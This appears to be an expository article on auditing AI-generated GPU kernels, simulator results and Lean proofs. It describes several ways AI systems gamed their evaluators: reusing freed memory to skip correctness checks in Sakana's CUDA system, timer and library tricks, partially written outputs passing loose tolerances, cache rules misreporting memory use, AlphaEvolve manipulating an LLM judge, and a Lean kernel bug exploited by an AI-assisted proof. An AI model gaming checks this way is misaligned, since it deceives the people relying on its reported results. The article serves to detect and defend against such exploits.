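so a kernel that is 1.235 times as fast, on an operation that takes 3% of the time, saves about 0.6%. When Agarwal and colleagues profiled a language model with 70 billion parameters, they found that 85.9% of its running time went to operations for which highly optimised kernels already exist. Operations that new kernels might plausibly improve took 8.9%. Even kernels that did this work in no time at all would therefore save less than 9%, and a claim to run such a model several times faster by replacing them would have to be wrong.

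### Sakana's claim of 10 to 100 times

On 20 February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented a system for writing kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming framework for GPUs. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop much like AlphaEvolve's, in which several language models propose kernels in batches of four, up to 40 for each operation.

The publicity centred on the largest gains, as in the headline of *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The report's typical gains were much smaller, with a median speed-up of 1.52× on the 186 of 250 tasks where the kernels at least matched default PyTorch. The report also featured gains above 50× but was inconsistent about them, giving the speed-up for one task as 128.51× in a chart and 84.67× in a table.

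X users soon ran the published kernels. One re-timed a kernel that Sakana had listed with a speedup of about 150 times and found it three times slower than the baseline. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that Sakana's original code was subtly wrong, according to a TechCrunch article that the blog Kowatek reposted as *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*.

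Within days, Sakana published a statement, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* preserves. It credited a user called main_horse with discovering that the system had found a way to "cheat". The system had used "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that, in a number of cases, let it avoid the correctness check, and it had found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana wrote that it had strengthened the evaluator, promised a revised paper and told readers "We deeply apologize for our oversight". (Import AI (2025), a newsletter, attributed the sentence about the memory exploit to the outside user, but the words are Sakana's own.)

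KernelBench describes how an exploit of this kind works. The evaluator runs the PyTorch program, stores the correct output and later releases that memory. The new kernel then allocates memory for its own output and receives the same block, with the correct answer still in it. If the kernel does nothing, the evaluator compares the old answer with itself, passes the kernel and records a very short run time. An evaluator can prevent this by filling the memory with meaningless numbers before the kernel starts.

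David Ha, Sakana's chief executive, told Nikkei Asia that preliminary results pointed to gains "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's summary of the interview. That would mean speed-ups of 1.1 to 2 times.

Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revised work in September 2025 as *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran an improved version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13. When they left out the tasks they considered compromised, the average fell to 1.49, which is within Ha's range. Sakana AI now shows the paper's abstract at the web address of the original announcement.

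The task itself can contribute much of a false win. In one example, the PyTorch baseline had to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on one diagonal. This only requires multiplying each row by one number, but the baseline carried out the full multiplication, zeros included. With 4,096 rows, it did 4,096 multiplications for each entry of the answer instead of one. The AI-written kernel only scaled the rows and was scored as 51 times faster. Its output was correct, but a PyTorch user could have had most of that speedup by rewriting one line.

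The other example was scored as a 124-fold speedup. Its task ended by applying softmax, which rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1, to lists with a single entry. The result is 1 whatever the input, so the kernel just used 1. The kernel is correct for this task but useless for any other. The task behind the 128.51 figure in the February report has a similar flaw, because it normalises some numbers, which fixes their average, and then takes the average. Sakana's later filter flagged that task because its output barely changes with the input.

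The 1.49 figure also depends on Sakana's filter, which excluded more than 80 of the 200 tasks. It flagged most of them only because Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged that the baseline was inefficient or did redundant work. Any mistakes the model made could have removed legitimate gains by flagging sound tasks or left in false gains by missing bad ones.

Lange and colleagues also built a benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several sets of starting values and input sizes and times it in more than one way. The best kernels reached speedups of about 2.5 times on it, though some lost their advantage on input sizes that the search had not used.

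Later work still uses the February kernels. Sakana released an archive of 30,615 of them and labelled 17,481 as correct, but that label came from the evaluator with the memory flaw. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used the archive as a comparison on 59 tasks, after screening it. For each task, the team reviewed the fastest kernel labelled correct. If it gamed the test or only called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest. They did not run the kernels and took the speed-ups from Sakana's own records, so their screening can remove a kernel that skips its work but can't correct a speed-up that Sakana mistimed.

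### The failures that KernelBench's authors list

Besides memory reuse, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes three common ways in which kernels earn undeserved scores. The simplest is to call PyTorch's own functions or an Nvidia library instead of writing a kernel. The output is correct and the measured time is real, so neither the correctness test nor the timing test detects the problem, but the AI system has not done what its developers will claim. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba, reports that Qwen3.7-Max passed 84.8% of the correctness tests, but its use of the required kernel language was only 43.8% because PyTorch did much of the computation.

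In a less obvious version, the program includes a real kernel but never calls it, so an evaluator that only searches the source code for a kernel will find one.

Other programs exploit the timer. A GPU can process several queues of work at once. If the kernel puts its calculation in one queue while the evaluator times another, the recorded time is close to zero, and the correct output still arrives in time for the comparison.

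The lab warns that new exploits keep appearing after it fixes the known ones, and that the new ones are often harder to detect. It recommends that people inspect every high-scoring result, even after all automatic checks.

Stanford's researchers also had to repair the tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had re-examined KernelBench early in 2025 and removed 43 tasks. Some had outputs so small that errors could go undetected, some gave nearly the same output for every input, and some reduced algebraically to a constant. The Stanford researchers replaced only the tasks they could not repair. They kept some of the redundant operations METR had flagged, because real programs contain them too. A speed-up on such a task can be useful to someone who runs that exact program, but it is poor evidence that the AI system writes good kernels in general.

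### The kernel scored at 283 times

The checks can still fail when a kernel neither reuses memory nor calls a library. Agarwal and colleagues found two such kernels among their own KernelBench results in 2026. Both computed softmax on an array with 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers. Each row of the answer adds up to 1, so a typical entry is about 1 ÷ 393,216, or 0.0000025. At the precision the researchers used, the evaluator accepted any difference up to 0.01, about 4,000 times a typical correct entry, so an array of zeros would have passed.

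One kernel scored a 283-fold speedup but wrote only 0.3% of its output. Its rows added up to 0.0026 instead of 1. Both numbers fit a program that fills in 1,024 of the 393,216 entries in each row, or 0.26%, and then stops.

The team investigated the reported 283-fold speed-up only because the speed was physically impossible. At two bytes per number, the array takes up 3.2 billion bytes, and softmax has to read it and write an output of the same size. Their GPU can move roughly 1.5 trillion bytes per second in practice, so the job needs about 4.3 milliseconds. A real 283-fold speed-up would therefore mean that PyTorch took at least 1.2 seconds.

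The other kernel scored a speed-up of 1.741 times, and for two days the team considered it their best result. It divided each row into blocks of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to each block separately. Every block added up to 1, so every row added up to 384 instead of 1. The entries were about 400 times too large, but they were still far below 0.01. A speed-up of 1.741 times is plausible, so no one had reason to suspect the score.

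KernelBench's automatic cheating detector missed both kernels because it looks for library calls, and the kernels made none. Both appeared in ordinary samples from a language model rather than in a search for speed, so a discovery system that selects for speed would probably find such kernels more often.

Stricter versions of the usual checks would not have helped much. *The FM Agent* reduced the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001, which is still about 40 times the correct value in this softmax task. *AutoKernel* (2026) tests each kernel on five inputs with a tolerance of 0.01, looks for infinite or undefined numbers and confirms that three runs give the same output. An array of zeros would pass all of these checks on the softmax task.

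The better remedy is to measure errors relative to the size of the correct answer. An array of zeros then has an error of 100%, however small the correct numbers are. Agarwal and colleagues now require an overall relative error below 2%. They also measure how much of the output the kernel wrote and test properties the answer must have, such as rows that add up to 1. They write that any one of these three checks catches both kernels, but the second check seems to miss the kernel that worked in blocks, because that kernel filled its whole output.

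How much of its output a kernel should write depends on the task. One legitimate kernel multiplies triangular matrices and writes only half of its output, because the other half is always zero. A rule that every kernel must fill its output would have rejected it, so the check compares the share of the output that a kernel writes with the share of nonzero numbers in PyTorch's answer.

Auditors can also get these checks wrong. Agarwal and colleagues counted ten measurement errors of their own over 19 experiments, two of which hid real results. In one case, they gave PyTorch's version and the new kernel different random weights, which made three correct kernels appear to have errors of 140%. In another, a validator reported that 100% of kernels had cheated when it had not tested any. They caught four of the ten errors by running a handwritten kernel they knew was good through the whole process.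 Auditors can do the same before accusing anyone of a false result.

### Checking a speed against physical limits

The calculation that exposed the kernel scored at 283 times needs only the size of the data and the specifications of the GPU. Suppose a kernel adds 1 to every number in an array of 1 GiB, which is 1,073,741,824 bytes. It has to read the whole array and write a new one, so it moves about 2.15 billion bytes. The main memory of an H100 can transfer at most 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The work therefore takes at least

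2.15 billion ÷ 3.35 trillion = 0.00064 seconds

or 0.64 milliseconds. If somebody reports 0.05 milliseconds, the memory would have had to run at 43 trillion bytes per second, almost 13 times its limit. The claim is impossible, and an auditor can reject it without seeing the code.

The GPU's arithmetic speed sets a second limit on how fast a kernel can run. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices at 16-bit precision. This takes about 137 billion operations, and an H100 can do at most about 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic takes at least about 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the three matrices takes only about 0.03 milliseconds and can happen at the same time, so the minimum runtime is still about 0.14 milliseconds. Real kernels rarely come close to this limit, and the lab suggests looking more closely at any that do.

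The auditor has to count only unavoidable work, because a faster method may need fewer operations than the textbook one, as in the diagonal matrix example. Repeated runs on the same small array can also legitimately beat the memory limit, because the array can stay in the GPU's cache, which is much faster than main memory. A 1 GiB array is far too large to fit in the cache.

Yang and colleagues build these physical limits into the score. They divide the shortest possible time by the kernel's time, so a perfect kernel scores 1 and any score above 1 reveals an error. This also removes the incentive to choose a slow baseline. But the best AI system they tested scored only 0.107 on average, so an exploit could run several times as fast as legitimate kernels of that quality and still score below 1. Catching a false claim of a modest speedup, such as 1.741 times, requires a better correctness test.

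### Simulators that rely on the candidate's own figures

Some evaluators have to simulate the conditions a program runs in as well as time it. For example, a cache stores recently used data for quick retrieval, and when it is full, it needs a rule for choosing what to remove. Researchers usually compare these rules in a simulator that replays recorded requests and counts how often the requested item is already in the cache.

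*VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena et al., 2027) used Claude Opus 4.5 in an evolutionary loop to write 50 rules for choosing which items to remove from a cache. They scored 3% to 5.1% better than FIFO, which removes the oldest item first, but part of this gain was false. Each rule can store notes about every item, such as how often it has been requested, and the simulator relies on the rule to report how much space these notes take. Several rules, including the best one, reported 16 bytes per item but used up to 40. The simulator therefore let in more items than the cache could hold, which raised the scores because a cache with more items can serve more requests.

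This advantage shrinks as items get larger, so the same exploit could decide one comparison and hardly affect another. If each item takes 100 bytes, the simulator counts 116 bytes where the rule uses 140, so the cache holds about 21% more than it should. With items of 4,096 bytes, the excess is only 0.6%.

After the researchers corrected the reports by hand, the best rule still improved on FIFO by 1.2% to 13.66%. This range may not be comparable to the earlier 3% to 5.1%, so it doesn't show how much of the original gain was false. But the remaining improvement shows that a rule can contain both an exploit and a useful idea. An auditor who finds an exploit should correct for it and score the rule again before calling the result worthless.

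A more capable coding agent did not use this loophole, but it made different mistakes. Four of its ten rules changed internal counters that the simulator lets rules read but not change. Another rule tried to release the same memory twice, which can crash a program. The evaluator missed this because the faulty code ran only when a particular item was deleted, and no test deleted it. This was an honest error in the sense used earlier, because it earned the rule no points.

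Dwivedula and colleagues responded by having the language model write only the function that ranks items. Their system, Vulcan, restricts this function to a small language that cannot allocate memory. Trusted code written by people collects the statistics and tracks space. The function therefore cannot misreport its memory use, so the evaluator doesn't need to test for it.

The restriction can be too strict. In one experiment, an existing rule selected eight items and the model's code could only choose among them. None of the resulting programs broke anything, but the best one improved on FIFO by 0.05% to 7.76%, almost exactly as much as a standard textbook rule.

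Their general approach also applies to other simulators. Auditors can list every number the evaluator accepts from the candidate, such as its memory use, its running time or its own count of errors, and measure each one independently. In Vulcan's case, that list would have led auditors directly to the 16 bytes.

### Language models inside the evaluator

Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a logic puzzle about questioning guards, with a cheap language model simulating the guards and an amount of money as the score. AlphaEvolve found a correct strategy, but it earned only $83 because the model simulated the guards badly. AlphaEvolve then raised the score to $110 by manipulating the model with text that had nothing to do with solving the puzzle.

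The evaluator marked down the right answer and rewarded the manipulation. Together, these errors were worse than either alone, because a search for the highest score had to abandon the solution the researchers wanted.

The same can happen whenever a language model judges a proof, an essay or a piece of code. An ordinary scoring program ignores comments in code, but a language model reads them, and their wording can affect its verdict. Averaging several of the judge's answers reduces random errors but does not help if the manipulation works every time. A stronger model should play the guards better, but it still reads whatever the candidate writes.

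A language model is therefore safer for rejecting candidates than for confirming results. Lange and colleagues used three of these judges to screen kernels before testing them on a GPU, which takes at least a minute per kernel. One judge checked for code that would not compile, one for faulty use of memory, and one for wrong numbers. On sets of 30 kernels, half of them faulty, they were right 82%, 80% and 73% of the time. With this screening, the share of working kernels among those that reached the GPU rose from 55–70% to 80–85%. A kernel that the judges wrongly approved still had to pass the GPU test, so their errors wasted time but could not by themselves produce a false record.

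The same judges would be far too weak as a final check, because a search can produce many exploits and only one has to get past them.

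## What a computer-checked proof settles

A proof's wording can sway a language model that judges it, but not a proof assistant such as Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics. This takes so many steps that in practice a computer has to do the checking. A proof that passes is very unlikely to contain a gap, but readers still need to know exactly which statement was checked and which assumptions the check relied on.

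### From a definition to a proof term

Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, in his slides *Lean*, gives a small example about odd numbers. It begins with a definition:

`def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1`

This means that n is odd if some natural number k satisfies n = 2k + 1. The next line states a proposition, that 3 is odd, and gives a proof after the `:=` sign:

`example : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩`

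The proof supplies 1 as the value of k and contains an instruction for Lean to work out that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. Lean turns this into a proof term, which is data that records every step, and the proof kernel checks the term against the rules of logic. If someone writes 2 instead of 1, the check fails, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

Longer proofs use tactics, commands that generate parts of the proof term automatically. A tactic can be faulty, and an AI system can choose the wrong one, but the kernel should reject any invalid term that results. The proof term therefore serves as a certificate, and *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms.

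### What the tick leaves open

In Lean, the editor shows a blue double tick beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The tick depends on everything the file imports. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the official Lean Language Reference, describes stricter checks.

Placeholders are easy to find. A user who writes `sorry` instead of a proof tells Lean to accept the statement for now. Lean still shows a tick beside a theorem that relies on another theorem whose proof is only `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` exposes this by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. For a complete proof, it normally lists no axioms beyond the three standard ones. If `sorryAx` appears, part of the proof is missing. Any other name is an extra assumption. It may stand for a calculation that the kernel did not check, or it may be the conjecture itself, which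 the proof then only has to cite.

A change in the list of axioms can also be harmless. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a website's audit of its own 26 Lean files, gives a one-line theorem for which Lean 4.36.0 lists one more standard axiom than Lean 4.35.0, though neither the file nor the theorem's meaning had changed. Two of the files no longer compiled under the newest release, so an auditor needs to know which Lean version the authors used.

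An assumed result from the literature may not appear in Lean's list of axioms. Authors who cannot formalize a published theorem can declare it as an axiom, which the list will show, or write it into their own theorem as a condition, so that Lean proves "if A holds, then B holds". The second kind of proof needs only the standard axioms, so people will notice the assumption only if they read the theorem's statement.

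The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* advises readers to confirm that the build includes the file with the main theorem, since otherwise a successful build is no evidence for the theorem. Because Lean is also a programming language, a file can run arbitrary commands while it compiles. Malicious code could damage the computer, add theorems that the kernel never checked, or change the notation so that a statement appears to mean something else. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones.

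A proof's size can also make it hard to check. Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He writes in his blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026) that his own machine ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, on which it compiled.

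### Why the definitions matter most

Buzzard's post includes a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement, because a statement doesn't have to be true to compile.

This mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the result. The dangerous mistakes are those that make a theorem easier to prove. If an AI system writes both the statement and the proof, it will succeed more often with statements that are accidentally too weak, just as a search for high scores favours candidates that trigger a bug.

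The amount of reading varies widely. In July 2026, a colleague sent Buzzard a 1,076-line Lean file with a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Grothendieck's. Buzzard writes in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that he needed less than five minutes to confirm it. The statement used only concepts from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, whose definitions experts have reviewed.

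The classification of finite simple groups is at the other extreme. The company Axiom announced a formal proof in 2026, and the file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is correct. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false, so there should be no proof. But a definition that let in too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof's existence would not reveal that error.

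### Comparing a proof with a trusted statement

Lean's comparator tool lets an auditor check a submission without reading most of it. The auditor writes a challenge file containing the statement, with a placeholder for the proof. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do, and exports the proof term as plain data. Then, outside the sandbox, where the submitted code cannot reach, it compares the proved statement with the challenge and runs the proof through the kernel again, and through other kernels if the auditor wishes. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, a pass guarantees that the submission proves the same statement, uses only the axioms the auditor allowed, and satisfies the kernel.

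The guarantee depends on the sandbox and comparator working correctly, and on the challenge meaning what the auditor intended. If a theorem needs definitions that Mathlib lacks, somebody has to add them to the challenge file and check them. For the finite simple groups, those definitions would still take thousands of lines.

Competitions use the same separation. LeanEval, a public benchmark of hard theorems, copies only the submitted proof files into a clean copy of each problem, ignoring any altered version of the statement, and then runs comparator. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* describes another tool that checks submissions against a fixed specification and guards against added axioms and code that manipulates Lean's environment.

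### Bugs in the kernel

AI systems often run Lean on every proof attempt. Lean's kernel then acts as the evaluator, and a long search could find a bug in it.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's file contained no placeholders and Lean's kernel accepted it, but the proof exploited a bug that let certain unused parts of nested definitions go unchecked. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported the bug. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

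A second kernel, nanoda, had also accepted the proof. Its author had written it independently in another programming language, and it did not share Lean's bug, but it had a different one that the proof also exploited. Nanoda's bug had already been fixed, but Kumar's check used a week-old copy. A third kernel, lean4lean, shared Lean's bug because its author had copied that part of Lean's design.

Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that such second checks are worth the effort. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. De Moura replies that the false proof needed separate bugs in two programs, and that independent checks still work if people keep them up to date. The Collatz case supports his advice about updates.

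Lean's developers have since introduced con-leche, a kernel that comes with a formal proof of its own consistency (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The proof shows that con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory is contradictory. Con-leche is written in Lean, so a fault in Lean's compiler could still affect it. A companion called con-ron therefore runs the same checking algorithm in Rust, which has a different compiler. One command now rechecks a proof with all of these kernels.

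So far, guarding against AI agents that exploit bugs in Lean is mostly a precaution. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an agent try this unless someone had explicitly asked it to.

### The proposition, the theorem and the announcement

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, a review of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026, distinguish three things that people easily run together:

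- the formal proposition, which is what the Lean code states
- the published theorem, which is what the paper states and argues for
- the advertised achievement, which is the broader accomplishment that people attribute to the theorem

A proof assistant can't check whether the proposition matches the theorem (statement correspondence). It also can't check whether the theorem amounts to the advertised achievement, which depends on the theorem's scope, earlier work and who deserves credit.

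OpenAI's much larger release of October 2026 included 290 results with Lean code. The Xena Project reports that for about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only Corollary 5.4. A reader who sees "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that a computer has confirmed the conjecture.

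Artificial Wasteland found the same problem on a smaller scale. Six kernels accepted all 26 of its files, but 13 statements on its web pages were stronger than what the files prove.

### A valid theorem about nothing

A theorem can match its published version word for word and still be empty. Consider this one:

*If n is a natural number and n² + 1 is divisible by 4, then n is prime.*

If n is even, then n² is divisible by 4, so n² + 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. If n is odd, say n = 2k + 1, then n² + 1 = 4k² + 4k + 2, which leaves a remainder of 2. So n² + 1 is never divisible by 4.

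The theorem is nevertheless true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. The proof assumes that n² + 1 is divisible by 4, derives a contradiction as above, and concludes that n is prime, because a contradiction implies everything. It contains no placeholder and needs no unusual axioms, and Comparator would confirm that it proves exactly this statement. But it does not show that any number is prime, and the same argument would work if the conclusion were that n is not prime, or that n equals 7.

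Logicians call a theorem vacuous if no object meets all its conditions. An auditor can rule this out by finding one object that does. If that is too hard, the auditor can try to derive a contradiction from the conditions. For example, a proof that n is both prime and not prime would show that no n meets them.

### The attack on the LeBrun–Salamon formalization

The LeBrun–Salamon conjecture is that the Wolf spaces are the only complete positive quaternionic Kähler manifolds, a family of highly structured curved spaces. Mathematicians had proved it for quaternionic dimensions 1 to 4. *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56* (Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to quaternionic dimension 14, which is 56 in ordinary dimensions because each quaternionic dimension counts as four.

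They wrote about 240,000 lines of Lean as an additional check. The formal proposition states only that these spaces are symmetric, while the published theorem also identifies them with the Wolf spaces. Mathlib still lacks much of the geometry, so the formal theorem assumes 16 published results for dimensions up to 12, and 17 for dimensions 13 and 14. The Lean proof also differs in part from the paper's proof, so it does not confirm every intermediate result in the paper.

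The team could check the assumed results by hand, but the code also contains about 500 definitions that are not in Mathlib. The AI model GPT-6-Astra classified seven of a sample of 50 as needing deep review. The researchers estimated that 40 to 50 of all the definitions would take significant work, although the sample would suggest about 70.

They identify two ways their theorem could be vacuous. The definitions might contradict one another, so that no space satisfies them. Or one of the assumed results might be false as written in Lean, so that the theorem's conditions could never hold.

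To look for such problems, they had a GPT-6-Astra agent attack the formalization, which then still assumed 48 published results, for several hours. They asked it to prove the conjecture in quaternionic dimension 15 or find a counterexample to one of the 48 results. The paper's own method stops at 14, and the team did not believe that 15 was within reach. If the agent had succeeded, it might have discovered new mathematics in a few hours, but more likely the assumptions would have been inconsistent, which would have made the Lean proofs for dimensions 1 to 14 worthless as evidence. The researchers could then have looked for the fault by tracing which assumptions the new proof used.

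The agent did not prove dimension 15, but it found errors in two of the 48 assumed results. In one case, the team had correctly copied a statement that was wrong in the literature. In the other, the Lean version did not match its source. They corrected both.

The failure to prove dimension 15 is weak evidence that the assumptions were sound. Two of them were wrong at the time, and Daura Serrano and colleagues note that deriving a formal contradiction from either would not have been easy. An audit that only tried to prove an overly strong result could have missed these errors. The agent found them because it also looked for counterexamples to individual assumptions.

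The team then proved many of the assumed results in Lean, which reduced the number of assumptions from 48 to at most 17. They have not yet constructed a Wolf space in Lean, so they have no formal example that satisfies the definitions. They consider constructing one more important than removing further assumptions. Their evidence that the formal theory is not vacuous is still indirect. For example, an automated comparison with the Lean code found small errors in the manuscript, which would be surprising if the theory were empty. They conclude that the formalization strongly supports their own checking but does not replace it.

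### The unit distance disproof

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than n, eventually staying below n^c for any fixed exponent c above 1, such as 1.001. An internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture in May 2026.

The conjecture is about how the number of unit distances grows as points are added, so no single set of points can refute it. The Jacobian counterexample took only a short calculation to check, but here people had to check an argument that covers infinitely many sets. Nine mathematicians did so within days. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a shorter proof that they verified themselves. It produces ever larger sets of n points with at least n^(1 + ε) unit distances, where ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Any fixed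 ε above zero refutes the conjecture. The AI proof relied on several prime numbers with a special property, and Will Sawin simplified the argument by noticing that one was enough.

The Lean formalization came in two steps, which Buzzard describes in the Xena Project post. By 26 May, the company Logical Intelligence had formalized the new argument assuming a deep theorem of number theory. That theorem takes more than 100 pages to prove, and in 2025 Buzzard had thought formalizing the theory behind it was a fantasy. On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete formalization that assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. OpenAI's Sol model had written 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, whereas Mathlib had taken nine years to reach 2.3 million.

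### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

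The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), explains why this was so quick. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Volunteers put that statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. The new definitions in his 17 million lines therefore could not affect what the theorem means. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, and several kernels accepted it, including con-leche and con-ron.

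Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled by 21 November and that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The results include the generalized hypothesis, which covers a wider class of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. The proof checker Nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the results rest.

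On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein ran comparator on this version, and after five hours comparator had matched the statements and all six kernels had accepted the proof. He ran it without comparator's sandbox because his university's computers did not allow it, but Andrew Sutherland at MIT ran the check with the sandbox and got the same result.

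The Riemann hypothesis is proved, but mathematicians are still working out how the proof works. Lean confirmed it before people understood it, whereas in the unit distance case people had already understood and simplified the argument when Lean confirmed it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms but doesn't yet fully prove any of them.

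## The public scrutiny of OpenAI's ten results of August 2026

OpenAI's release of 1 August 2026 gave outsiders much more to judge than the Riemann hypothesis, which was a single statement whose Lean version experts had vetted in advance. The release contained ten results from eight fields, all produced by an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI published a post titled *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, along with a 249-page manuscript of the same title, Lean files for all ten results, and the model's written account of how it found them. According to the post, the model produced the arguments, people turned them into manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized them. The same model therefore helped produce both the published theorems and the formal propositions that are supposed to match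 them.

The post put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, notes that this excludes the cost of training the model and the human work around it. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had also tried other major problems without success. Without a count of those failures, nobody can calculate the model's success rate, though the failures don't affect whether the ten proofs are correct.

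The fullest record of outside checking comes from a small project run by Sienicki and Sienicki. By 27 August they had collected 18 assessments, which cover the chapters unevenly.

| Chapter | Claimed result | Assessments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tighter upper limit on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space | 2 |
| 2 | Tighter upper limits on the size of binary and spherical codes | 2 |
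| 3 | A group that is not sofic | 2 |
| 4 | Infinitely many groups that refute Connes's rigidity conjecture | 1 |
| 5 | A higher minimum number of steps for computing the permanent, a relative of the determinant | 3 |
| 6 | An exponentially falling chance of winning many quantum games at once | 1 |
| 7 | Proof that even approximating the nearest point of a lattice is hard | 2 |
| 8 | The largest volume of certain convex bodies | 2 |
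| 9 | A faster-growing lower bound for multicolour Ramsey numbers | 1 |
| 10 | Counterexamples to two conjectures about networks | 2 |

None of the assessments contains a confirmed error in a main result that has survived review. But some reviewers worked through individual lemmas, while others looked mainly at the structure of the proof or the quality of the writing. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the 18 documents do not represent 18 independent reviewers. They took part in the reviewing and used generative AI in preparing their article. Papers by specialists who worked with the results are better evidence, where they exist.

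In the version of 2 August, the metadata accompanying the Lean files listed no `sorry` placeholders in the main proof of any of the ten results. A search of the whole repository may still find some, because challenge files can contain them on purpose. Even if the files build cleanly, human readers would still have to check that the formal statements match those in the manuscript, that the manuscript's own arguments are sound, and that its results are new.

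### The counterexamples to Connes's conjecture

Chapter 4 is a good test of such a reading because its theorem depends on several advanced definitions. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians can use a group G to build an algebra called the group von Neumann algebra, written L(G). Different groups sometimes produce the same algebra.

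The smallest examples have four elements. One group works like a clock with four hours, where moving forward one hour four times brings you back to the start. The other works like two light switches, where doing any operation twice undoes it. The groups are different, but both algebras consist of lists of four complex numbers, added and multiplied entry by entry, so you can't tell from the algebra which group it came from.

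In the early 1980s, Alain Connes conjectured that different groups cannot share the same algebra if they have two properties. The first, called ICC, is that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, which are the elements that play the same role elsewhere in the group. The second is Kazhdan's property (T), a strong form of rigidity. OpenAI announced infinitely many different groups that have both properties and share one algebra.

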